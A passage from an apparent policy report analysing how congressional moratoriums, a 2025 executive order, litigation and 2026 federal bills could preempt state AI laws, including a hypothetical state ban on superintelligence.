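This dependence comes mainly from the income tax, which brings in well over half of the state's general fund. The top 1 percent of earners often pay around 40 percent of that tax, and many of them receive much of their pay in shares. California taxes those shares as wages when employees receive them and taxes any later gain at the same rates, up to 13.3 percent. If employees of AI companies made $10 billion from shares in a year, the state could collect up to about $1.3 billion. That revenue would halve if share prices halved, even if every employee stayed in California.

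A cap on self-improvement could therefore cost the state money if companies moved their researchers elsewhere or if investors decided that slower companies were worth less. The effect on share prices may be smaller than officials fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 on the morning Amodei announced the company's waiting period, according to Parekh. Anthropic had also delayed a major stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. One morning of trading is weak evidence, since other news may have moved the price and investors may have expected competitors to face the same rule. Investors would have less reason for optimism about a cap that applied only in California.

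The state has meanwhile been looking for ways to get more money from the industry. Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption* describes an earlier order requiring the Government Operations Agency, which also wrote the November report, to recommend by October 15 changes to the incentives for AI development. The options included voluntary or mandatory programs to direct part of AI companies' revenue to the public good. The law firm warned that a mandatory program could mean a state levy.

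The November report suggests funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, from a different source, a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The surcharge would bring in more when the state inspected companies more closely. Taking a share of the companies' revenue would give the officials in charge of a cap another reason not to impose it, because the state would collect more when the companies grew faster.

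## The 2025 fight in Congress over a moratorium on state AI laws

Any limit that California or New York puts on AI developers will last only if Congress doesn't override it. Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, and failed both times. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, and in December House leaders gave up on adding a similar one to the annual defense bill. States kept their authority over AI of every kind, although hardly anyone in the debate was defending a power to ban superintelligence.

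### The House text

The moratorium began as a short passage in President Trump's main tax and spending bill, a 1,038-page document. The House text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce.

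The moratorium's definitions were broad. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that used AI even in part, and ordinary data analysis that produced a score could count as an automated decision system. Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 existing laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

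States could still have enforced:

- laws whose main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI, or to simplify permits and similar procedures for it
- requirements in general laws that treated AI like any other technology with a comparable function
- reasonable fees that reflected costs and did not single out AI
- any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty

The drafting was loose. The word "and" connects the first three items, so read literally, a law had to satisfy all of them, and an ordinary consumer protection law would have failed because it does not exist to help AI companies. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide from the free-market R Street Institute, treats the items as separate exceptions, which is probably what the sponsors meant.

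The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, largely along party lines. The vote is poor evidence of members' views on AI because the bill also covered taxes, immigration and health care. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she had not known the moratorium was in it.

### Why the Senate tied it to broadband

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from these bills if they have no effect on the federal budget or only an incidental one. A ban on enforcing state laws does not in itself spend or raise federal money.

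Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore attached the moratorium to a federal program that gives states $42.45 billion for high-speed internet. His version of June 5 added $500 million for AI infrastructure and withheld it from states that regulated AI. But the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* reproduces the bill text, which also prohibited such regulation whether or not a state took the money. The text also left out the House exception for criminal penalties.

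The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, raised concerns, and Cruz rewrote the provision to bind only states that accepted funds. Axios (2025) reported that the provision was also given a gentler name, a "temporary pause".

Senators then argued about how much money a state could lose. Cruz's committee maintained that only states that took some of the new $500 million would have to agree to the pause. *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a commentary from the think tank LawAI, pointed to a clause that would have let the Commerce Department take back any broadband grant from a state that broke the conditions. The new money was only 1.2 percent of the program, but a state that accepted a few million dollars of it and then lost a dispute over one AI law could have forfeited its whole share of the original $42.45 billion.

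Bullock and Arnold also thought companies could probably have enforced the moratorium themselves. Courts have let private parties sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. If so, an AI developer could have sued a state without waiting for the federal government to act.

### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

Cruz's main Republican opponent was Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. In May, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted her as saying that until Congress passed something "federally preemptive, we can't call for a moratorium on these things."

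On June 29 the two senators agreed on a pause of five years instead of ten. It would have exempted laws on child safety online, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, as long as they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in a second commentary, *The AI Moratorium*, that this condition probably canceled the exemption. A law against AI voice copies, for example, falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden is disproportionate almost by definition.

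Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. That night, Cruz told the Senate that the agreement "would have passed easily" and blamed outside interests for its collapse (Congressional Record, 2025). He withdrew the compromise and suggested removing the whole provision by voice vote, because many colleagues would rather not vote on the matter. Blackburn asked for a roll call. At 4:24 a.m. on July 1, the Senate removed the provision, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

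Cruz voted to delete his own moratorium. By then it was certain to lose, because Democrats were united against it and the Republican majority was too small to survive a few defections. Senators who supported the moratorium had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and could expect campaign ads about deepfakes and children if they did. Removing it also made the rest of the bill easier for some conservatives to support, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

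Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, opposed the moratorium but attributed its defeat to bad drafting and the convoluted approach that the budget rules required, rather than to a rejection of the whole idea. Cruz had an obvious reason to exaggerate how close the compromise came to passing. But Blackburn told the Senate that she regretted the failure to reach a compromise, so better wording might have produced a five-year pause.

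The senators' speeches show what they wanted to protect better than the 99-1 vote does. Blackburn praised states for protecting children online and entertainers' likenesses. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who sponsored the amendment with her, mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. These are all uses of AI, and Tennessee can protect its musicians without deciding what a company in San Francisco may train. A Californian ban on superintelligence would be meant to decide what companies may train. Cantwell also hoped for a federal framework that would speed up American leadership in AI. A senator could consistently have voted with her in July and then voted to override a state ban.

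### The attempt through the defense bill

Republican leaders tried again in November. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year and members are reluctant to vote down. President Trump endorsed "one Federal Standard" on November 18. Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* reported that leaders were also considering combining preemption with rules to protect children online. Such rules would have partly addressed Blackburn's objection.

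The defense bill did not have to satisfy the Byrd rule, but it needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. Opponents organized within days. A bipartisan group of 280 state lawmakers, which later grew to more than 290, wrote to Congress that a blanket prohibition would "abruptly cut off active democratic debate in statehouses", according to Smart Cities Dive, a news site about local government. Thirty-six state attorneys general sent their own letter on November 25, published by their national association, NAAG (2025). They warned about scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions with chatbots, especially for children and older people.

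David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led a late push for the measure with support from major developers, but it failed. On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported fierce opposition from Democrats and from several Republican lawmakers and governors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called it "a terrible provision", according to Fisher Phillips.

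Republican leaders had also never made the moratorium's wording clear, so opponents could assume that it resembled the July version, and wavering members had no specific exemptions to point to. Leaders most likely dropped the moratorium because it divided their party and could have delayed a bill they had to pass, not because they had changed their minds. Scalise said they were "still looking at other places". Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws later that month, and a House draft in 2026 proposed a three-year moratorium.

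### The case for one national rule

Companies complained most about the cost of following many different laws. According to an Associated Press story carried by PBS, OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of regulation. Frazier and Thierer gave New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill as examples, since each would have required its own reports or audits from developers. New York has since copied much of California's law, which makes the New York example less persuasive.

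The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035 through cheaper purchasing and extra tax revenue from faster growth, according to S&P Global (2025). The estimate deserves caution because few of the state laws had taken effect and there was little evidence of how much they slowed anyone down.

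Supporters also argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Cruz told the Senate that China "hated the deal" with Blackburn, though he offered no evidence. Supporters said the Constitution gives Congress the power to keep interstate commerce open, which it has used for airlines, trucking and telecommunications. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed one of the country's broadest AI laws, also generally supported a moratorium to give Congress time to write a national one.

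The cost of complying with 50 different rules would be a weak objection to state bans on superintelligence. If every state passed the same ban, a company could comply with all of them by not building superintelligence. Its real objection would be to the prohibition itself, and the argument about China is a much stronger case against that, since a state ban would not bind a Chinese developer.

A single state can also provoke Congress by effectively setting a rule for the whole country. Fu and Phillips-Robins give the example of Vermont, which passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a bill that replaced it with a much weaker national standard. They think Congress has good reason to intervene when a state's rule is an outlier, is badly designed, and is likely to become the national rule in practice.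 A California ban on superintelligence would be an outlier and could well become the national rule. If it did, the fight would be over whether it was badly designed.

### The case for leaving states free

Opponents mainly objected that Congress would be removing state laws without replacing them. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, told Tech Brew that he did not want a permanent patchwork of state laws either, but that the moratorium was "a push to ban states from doing anything". Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has usually written a federal rule when it has displaced state ones.

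Frazier and Thierer replied that general laws on deception, discrimination and defective products would still apply to AI. This is a reasonable answer for a chatbot that misleads customers but a poor one for superintelligence, because those laws mostly provide a remedy after somebody has been harmed.

Child safety persuaded many people who had no view on frontier models. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online asked senators to remove the provision. Others cared most about states' rights. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led a majority of Republican governors in opposing the moratorium, and called the July vote "a monumental win" for the governors. By the Senate Commerce Committee's count, 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general opposed it, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress. In June, 260 Republican state lawmakers,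 259 Democrats and one independent signed a joint letter against it, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025).

This coalition was broad because its members did not have to agree on what states should do. A Republican governor who wanted to punish deepfakes and a Californian who wanted to regulate OpenAI could both agree that states should be free to pass their own AI laws. Many of them would have disagreed about a bill to ban superintelligence.

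### Would the moratorium have blocked a ban on superintelligence?

If California had passed a law forbidding anyone to develop superintelligence, its ability to enforce that law would have depended on which version of the moratorium Congress adopted and on how the state punished violations.

| | House bill, May | First Senate version, June 5 | Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
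| Length | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| States bound | All | All, on a literal reading | Those that took the new money |
| Ban with civil penalties only | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked in those states |
| Ban with criminal penalties | Prosecution allowed | Blocked | Blocked in those states |

Under the House text, California could not have used fines or injunctions to enforce a purely civil ban. The exception for general laws would not have applied, because the ban would have singled out AI and no other technology has a function comparable to superintelligence.

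A state ban backed by prison terms, like those in Bernie Sanders's federal bill, would have had a good chance of surviving the moratorium. The House exception covered any provision "to the extent that" violating it carried a criminal penalty. Companies would have argued that this allowed only prosecutions. A Senate Commerce Committee memo on deepfakes made a similar distinction, under which states could have kept their criminal penalties but victims would have lost the right to sue under AI-specific laws. If courts had agreed with the companies, California could have prosecuted executives but could not have asked a judge to halt a training run.

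California could also have argued that a model still in training, which nobody has sold or released, has not "entered into interstate commerce". Frazier and Thierer note that courts sometimes read unclear preemption clauses narrowly to preserve state powers, though lawyers dispute whether they should do so when Congress has expressly preempted state law. A company would have answered that it trained the model with chips, staff and rented computers from several states. California's argument would not have helped a state that wanted to ban the release of a superintelligence.

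The state could also have challenged the moratorium as unconstitutional. The House text did not regulate private companies, so it may have violated the Supreme Court's rule that Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate.

The Cruz–Blackburn compromise had no criminal exception, but a state could have avoided the moratorium by refusing the money. The new fund, excluding $25 million reserved for negotiating bulk contracts, would have given each of the 50 states about $9.5 million if divided equally. A state prepared to risk losing its AI industry would hardly have changed course for that amount. States that took the money could still have used their general laws, expressly including those on unfair or deceptive practices, as long as these did not unduly burden AI. California could therefore probably have taken its share and still sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, but it could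 not have enforced a ban on superintelligence until 2030.

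## The White House campaign against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, nine days after House leaders gave up on using the defense bill to block state AI laws, President Trump signed an executive order against those laws. A president cannot repeal a state law but can have the Justice Department sue over it, tell agencies to interpret existing federal law as conflicting with it, put conditions on some federal money, and pressure state politicians. Trump has tried all four. Colorado rewrote its main AI law under this pressure, and AI bills failed in two Republican states. But by early December 2026, no court had struck down a state AI law at the administration's request, and the administration was not known to have sued over California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

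### What Trump ordered

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) sets out a policy of "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework and assigns five tasks to four agencies.

| Agency | Task | Legal basis | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Challenge state AI laws in court | The Constitution and existing federal law | January 10 | Task force formed; took part in two cases |
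| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws | Its role as adviser on communications policy | March 11 | No list known |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to listed states | The federal broadband program | March 11 | No notice on AI laws known |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard | Communications law | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list |
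| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when state laws require companies to deceive | Ban on deceptive business practices | March 11 | Proposed statement issued July 1 |

In the order, Trump criticized only one state law, Colorado's. An earlier draft had also criticized SB 53, according to Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, but the final text does not mention it. The RAISE Act was not yet law, as Governor Hochul signed it eight days after the order.

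### The Justice Department's task force

Trump ordered the Justice Department to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The attorney general can sue without new authority from Congress, but a judge decides whether the state's law is unlawful.

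The department formed the task force on January 9, 2026. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) points out that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, and that it is harder for the department when no company has already sued. Jung, who works for the technology policy group TechFreedom, makes these points despite believing that federal oversight of AI has a firm constitutional basis.

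A ban on superintelligence would be an obvious target because the department could cite the prohibition itself as a threat to American dominance in AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't restrict what companies can build, so the department would have to argue that their paperwork requirements threaten that dominance.

### The missing list and the broadband money

Trump told the Commerce Department to identify, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The second category could include SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both mainly require disclosures. A ban on superintelligence fits neither category, but Commerce could still list it for conflicting with the general policy.

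The courts will decide whether disclosure laws violate the First Amendment, and California won an early ruling. In March 2026, a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to halt a different California law, which requires companies to summarize the data they train their AI systems on. The judge found that Elon Musk's company xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win on free speech or any other constitutional ground, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

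Commerce had not published its list by June 22, when Jung wrote, and is not known to have done so since. The list would have no legal force, but states on it could lose money from the federal broadband program.

Trump's order covers only the program's "non-deployment" funds, the money left after states have paid to build networks. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) put the delayed money at about $20 billion. If the 50 states shared it equally, each would get about $400 million, roughly 40 times its share of the new fund that Senator Cruz tried to use in 2025.

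The legal basis for withholding this money is doubtful. Congress created the program in 2021 and did not make state AI laws a condition. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court held that conditions on federal grants to states must be unambiguous and related to the purpose of the spending. An agency also generally cannot add conditions that Congress has not authorized. The order seems written to meet this objection, since it withholds money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" and requires Commerce to explain how varied state AI laws threaten broadband projects.

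Even so, the threat led lawmakers in Virginia to hold back on AI bills before anyone had carried it out, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Without a list, they couldn't know which bills were safe.

A related dispute, though not about AI laws, suggests that California would rather accept federal money and fight about the conditions than turn it down. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reported that accepting a $1.42 billion grant for building networks would leave the state unable to enforce its internet regulations for 14 years. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that California took the money but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules, among others. Two days later, *NTIA Not Swayed by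 California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the federal agency in charge had not changed its position.

Trump also told every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. A state with an AI law that conflicts with federal policy might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it receives the money. If California signed one that covered a superintelligence ban, the ban would remain law but go unenforced during that period. No such agreement on SB 53 or the RAISE Act has become public.

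### The two commissions

Trump wants the FCC to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones, which is the most direct threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The FCC's legal position would be weak, because the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency cannot preempt state law unless Congress has given it the power to act. Congress gave the FCC authority over communication by wire and radio, and training a model is neither. A reporting standard would also do little against a ban, because a company could file reports with the FCC and still obey a state law against building superintelligence.

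The FTC enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2–0 to seek comments on its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The commission argues that a company may deceive customers by steering a model's answers away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. A state law that required such deception would conflict with Section 5, and federal law would prevail.

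The FTC again uses Colorado as its example, not California or New York. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the proposal appeared almost four months late, after Colorado had repealed the law that Trump complained about. The FTC's theory would not help against a superintelligence ban, because a system that nobody has built cannot give customers misleading answers.

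### How Colorado's law fell

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was meant to stop algorithms from discriminating in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. It required companies to disclose information about their systems and guard against both intentional and unintentional discrimination. NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026) quotes Governor Jared Polis worrying about the act's effect on the industry and says he urged legislators to revise it and delay it until January 2027. They delayed it only until June 30, 2026.

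xAI sued on April 9, 2026. It argued that the act violated the First Amendment by forcing developers to redesign their models' outputs around the state's views, according to the National Law Review (2026). It also relied on due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24 and used only the equal protection argument. It claimed that companies would have to discriminate by race or sex to even out their systems' results, and that Colorado unlawfully exempted discrimination intended to increase diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

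The department probably chose this argument partly because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join existing lawsuits about equal protection. It could not use that law to join a lawsuit against a ban on superintelligence, because the ban would treat people of every race and sex alike.

That same day, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to suspend the case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado could not penalize any violation until at least 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

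The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) shows that the judge approved an agreement between the parties. The judge did not find any part of the act unconstitutional. MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026) quotes the judge's reasons, which include saving everyone the cost of litigation. Jung nevertheless calls the outcome the task force's first win and writes that the court "fully blocked enforcement".

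The legislature then made the case largely moot. On May 14, 35 days after xAI sued, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower one. Companies must comply with the new version from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the replacement as based on giving people notice. The FTC later criticized the revised act as well.

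The judge never ruled on the act, so the case shows little about how strong such laws are in court and more about the politics around them. Colorado was defending a law that its governor disliked and its legislature was willing to replace, so the federal government won without having to prove anything. A governor who signed a superintelligence ban reluctantly, to satisfy voters or the legislature, might give in just as quickly.

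### Minnesota held out

Minnesota's law is a useful comparison because it is a ban. It forbids AI tools that "nudify" people by turning ordinary photographs into realistic sexual images, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. Legislators passed it by a combined 197 votes to 1. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect.

The Justice Department again supported xAI, this time through a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without joining the case. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department cited Trump's order, objected that the ban covered more images than federal law does, and warned of harm to national and economic security.

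Trump's order says his proposals to Congress should leave state child safety laws alone, and Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, said people had used such apps to make child sexual abuse material. But the exemption did not protect Minnesota, because it limits only the White House's proposals to Congress, not the Justice Department's actions.

Ellison fought the case, and a federal judge twice refused to block the ban, on July 31 and September 4. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the judge's finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". By then xAI had changed its Grok chatbot in Minnesota, according to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). A state can therefore ban an AI product over the federal government's objections, at least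 for a while, and a large company may comply.

The decision would be a weak precedent for a ban on superintelligence. AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, notes that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay of nearly three months and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win the case. xAI has appealed. A frontier developer would sue over a superintelligence ban within days, and could easily show that stopping a training run would cost it a great deal. The judge also called the harm from nudification "undisputed", whereas companies would contest the harm from a superintelligence that does not exist yet.

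### Pressure on Utah and Florida

The White House cannot expect to gain much by lobbying Democratic legislators in California or New York, but Republican legislators have reasons to listen to a Republican president. MultiState counts direct political pressure on allies in Utah and Florida as one of the administration's three main tactics against state AI laws.

In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored HB 286, a transparency bill similar to SB 53. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans and would have protected whistleblowers. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's leadership in a short memo that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill died when the session ended in March.

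The administration opposed Utah's bill even though it would not have banned any model, and the memo did not suggest changes that would have made it acceptable. If the White House considered a bill on safety plans unfixable in a friendly state, it would also oppose a ban on superintelligence there.

In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis backed SB 482, an "AI Bill of Rights" that dealt mainly with consumers. It would have required parental consent for children to use companion chatbots, for example. The state Senate passed it by a wide margin, but the House, also Republican-controlled, let it die in the regular session. The House speaker wanted to leave the subject to the federal government.

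DeSantis had openly defied Trump. Four days after the order, a Politico headline quoted him: "We have a right to do this". Duball reports that he and Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders had already spoken out in November 2025 against the renewed push for preemption, and that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri suspected that stronger industry lobbying was behind it. Fiefia also argued that states should keep their power to act. These Republicans mostly wanted to protect children and consumers, and none had proposed banning superintelligence.

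A conservative state could still be the first to pass a ban, though California and New York are more likely to. A state with no frontier lab would lose few jobs and little tax revenue by passing one, and some Republican politicians distrust the industry as much as any Democrat. But the experience in Utah and Florida suggests that the president can stop a bill by persuading the leaders of just one chamber, and even a governor as prominent as DeSantis could not overcome that. The odds would improve if Trump changed his view of superintelligence, or once a different president took office.

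A ban in a state without frontier labs would also accomplish less. If Utah forbade the development of superintelligence inside its borders, no company in San Francisco would have to change its plans. The law might still matter as an example, especially since Republicans in Congress could not dismiss it as a Californian idea.

### EPIC's case against the White House

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, has opposed each of these federal moves. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote four days after the order that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) applies the same argument to agencies. It argues that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, that Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI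 laws, and that neither an executive order nor a policy statement can substitute for such a law.

The administration argues that it does not need a new law because existing ones already override some state rules. Congress passed Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices, and if a state law required a company to deceive people, the company could not obey both. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the proposal as aimed at companies that steer their systems toward undisclosed goals. Similarly, Trump's order directs the Justice Department to argue in court that the Constitution or a federal rule already makes a state law invalid, rather than declaring any state law void itself.

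This answer is reasonable in principle. EPIC goes slightly too far if it means that an agency can never displace state law, because agencies often do so through regulations that Congress has authorized them to write. But the FTC has only proposed a statement of its views, which has much less legal force than a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to a federal agency's announcement that its drug labeling rules preempted state law.

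The FTC also weakens its own argument by conceding that a company may be able to avoid deception by telling customers truthfully what its model aims to do. If so, the company can obey both Colorado's law and Section 5, and the conflict mostly disappears. EPIC adds that complying with laws that protect consumers is not deceptive in the first place.

The Justice Department has a similar problem. Danielle Davis of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies told Duball that the department usually acts after Congress has set a clear federal standard, but here it "would be using litigation to create one". In a related ruling, *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that federal enforcement priorities do not by themselves preempt state law.

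The White House has partly accepted the point by asking Congress for a statute. On March 20, 2026, it published a legislative framework to preempt state laws that unduly burden AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework would shield developers from some lawsuits and avoid creating a new regulatory agency. The framework also recommends barring states from regulating AI development, which it treats as inherently interstate and tied to national security. That recommendation would rule out a state ban on superintelligence, but it has no legal effect unless Congress adopts it.

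Trump's order requires his proposals to Congress to spare state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure". This exemption more likely covers laws on where companies may build data centers than the limits on computing power in New York's RAISE Act 2.0, since a limit on training would defeat the purpose of the framework.

### Could federal testing and export controls displace a ban?

The administration gained a different argument against state AI laws in 2026, when it began to intervene in the release of frontier models. In June Trump ordered a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open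 Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these interventions amount to licensing, although the order disclaims a licensing requirement.

A developer fighting a state ban could cite these events to argue for field preemption, on the ground that the federal government already regulates frontier models. It would say that federal officials now test the most capable models, decide when some are too dangerous to release, and weigh those dangers against competition with China. The Justice Department has also formed a second AI task force, which *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. A state ban would overrule federal officials who had examined a system and found it acceptable.

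A court would probably reject this argument today. Field preemption depends on what Congress intended, and Congress has not set up a system for approving AI models. A program that companies are free to decline can hardly occupy a field. The program's procedures are also secret, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), and a judge would struggle to find that secret, optional procedures had replaced state law. Jung writes that a Senate bill to give the federal AI testing center a firm legal basis would let agencies occupy the field, which implies that they do not occupy it yet.

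Export controls are a better basis because they rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. But that act covers transfers of technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. It doesn't give anyone a right to develop technology at home, and a company that stopped work on superintelligence wouldn't violate any export rule.

The developer could still argue that a ban interferes with the act's purposes, which include keeping the United States ahead in technology. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Congress had let the president adjust sanctions on Burma as diplomacy required, and the state law reduced that flexibility, even though companies could obey both laws. The comparison is imperfect because the Massachusetts law targeted a foreign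 country, while a superintelligence ban would regulate research within the state.

An international agreement could make a state ban harder to defend. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because the law conflicted with agreements the president had made with other governments. Congress had not passed a statute on the subject. If a president agreed with China on terms for developing superintelligence, a company could argue that California may not forbid what the agreement allows. If the two countries agreed not to build it, a state ban would support federal policy and have a much better chance of surviving in court.

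## The 2026 bills in Congress on state rules for AI development

The White House has little power to displace state AI laws unless Congress passes a statute. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but let them regulate how people use the models. A ban on superintelligence regulates development, so the draft would have blocked it. In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill that might not block a ban, but Congress has passed neither.

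### What the draft would have done

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) quotes a provision that would have barred states from establishing, keeping in effect or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

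The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists three exceptions: laws of general applicability, laws on the use or deployment of AI, and common law remedies (lawsuits based on judge-made rules such as negligence). It does not list an exception for criminal penalties like the one that might have saved a state ban under the House moratorium of 2025. Because the draft forbade states even to establish the laws it preempted, a state probably could not have passed a ban in 2027 and delayed its effect until the three years were over.

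In exchange, Congress would have created federal rules for frontier models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and admit outside auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would have licensed the auditors. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the first audit would have been due within a year of enactment, with further audits every six months. The auditors would have judged both whether a company followed its own framework and whether its precautions were adequate.

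Bullock considers this the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, largely because the Commerce Department could write more detailed regulations than any state agency has the staff to write. He also found a serious gap in the plan, which would let CAISI penalize a company for refusing to hire an auditor but left unclear what would happen if the company hired one and ignored the findings.

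Another gap, more important for superintelligence, was that the federal duties applied only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the bar on state laws covered any AI model. A company with no revenue yet would have been exempt from the federal rules, and California and New York could not have imposed their own.

### Four state measures under the draft

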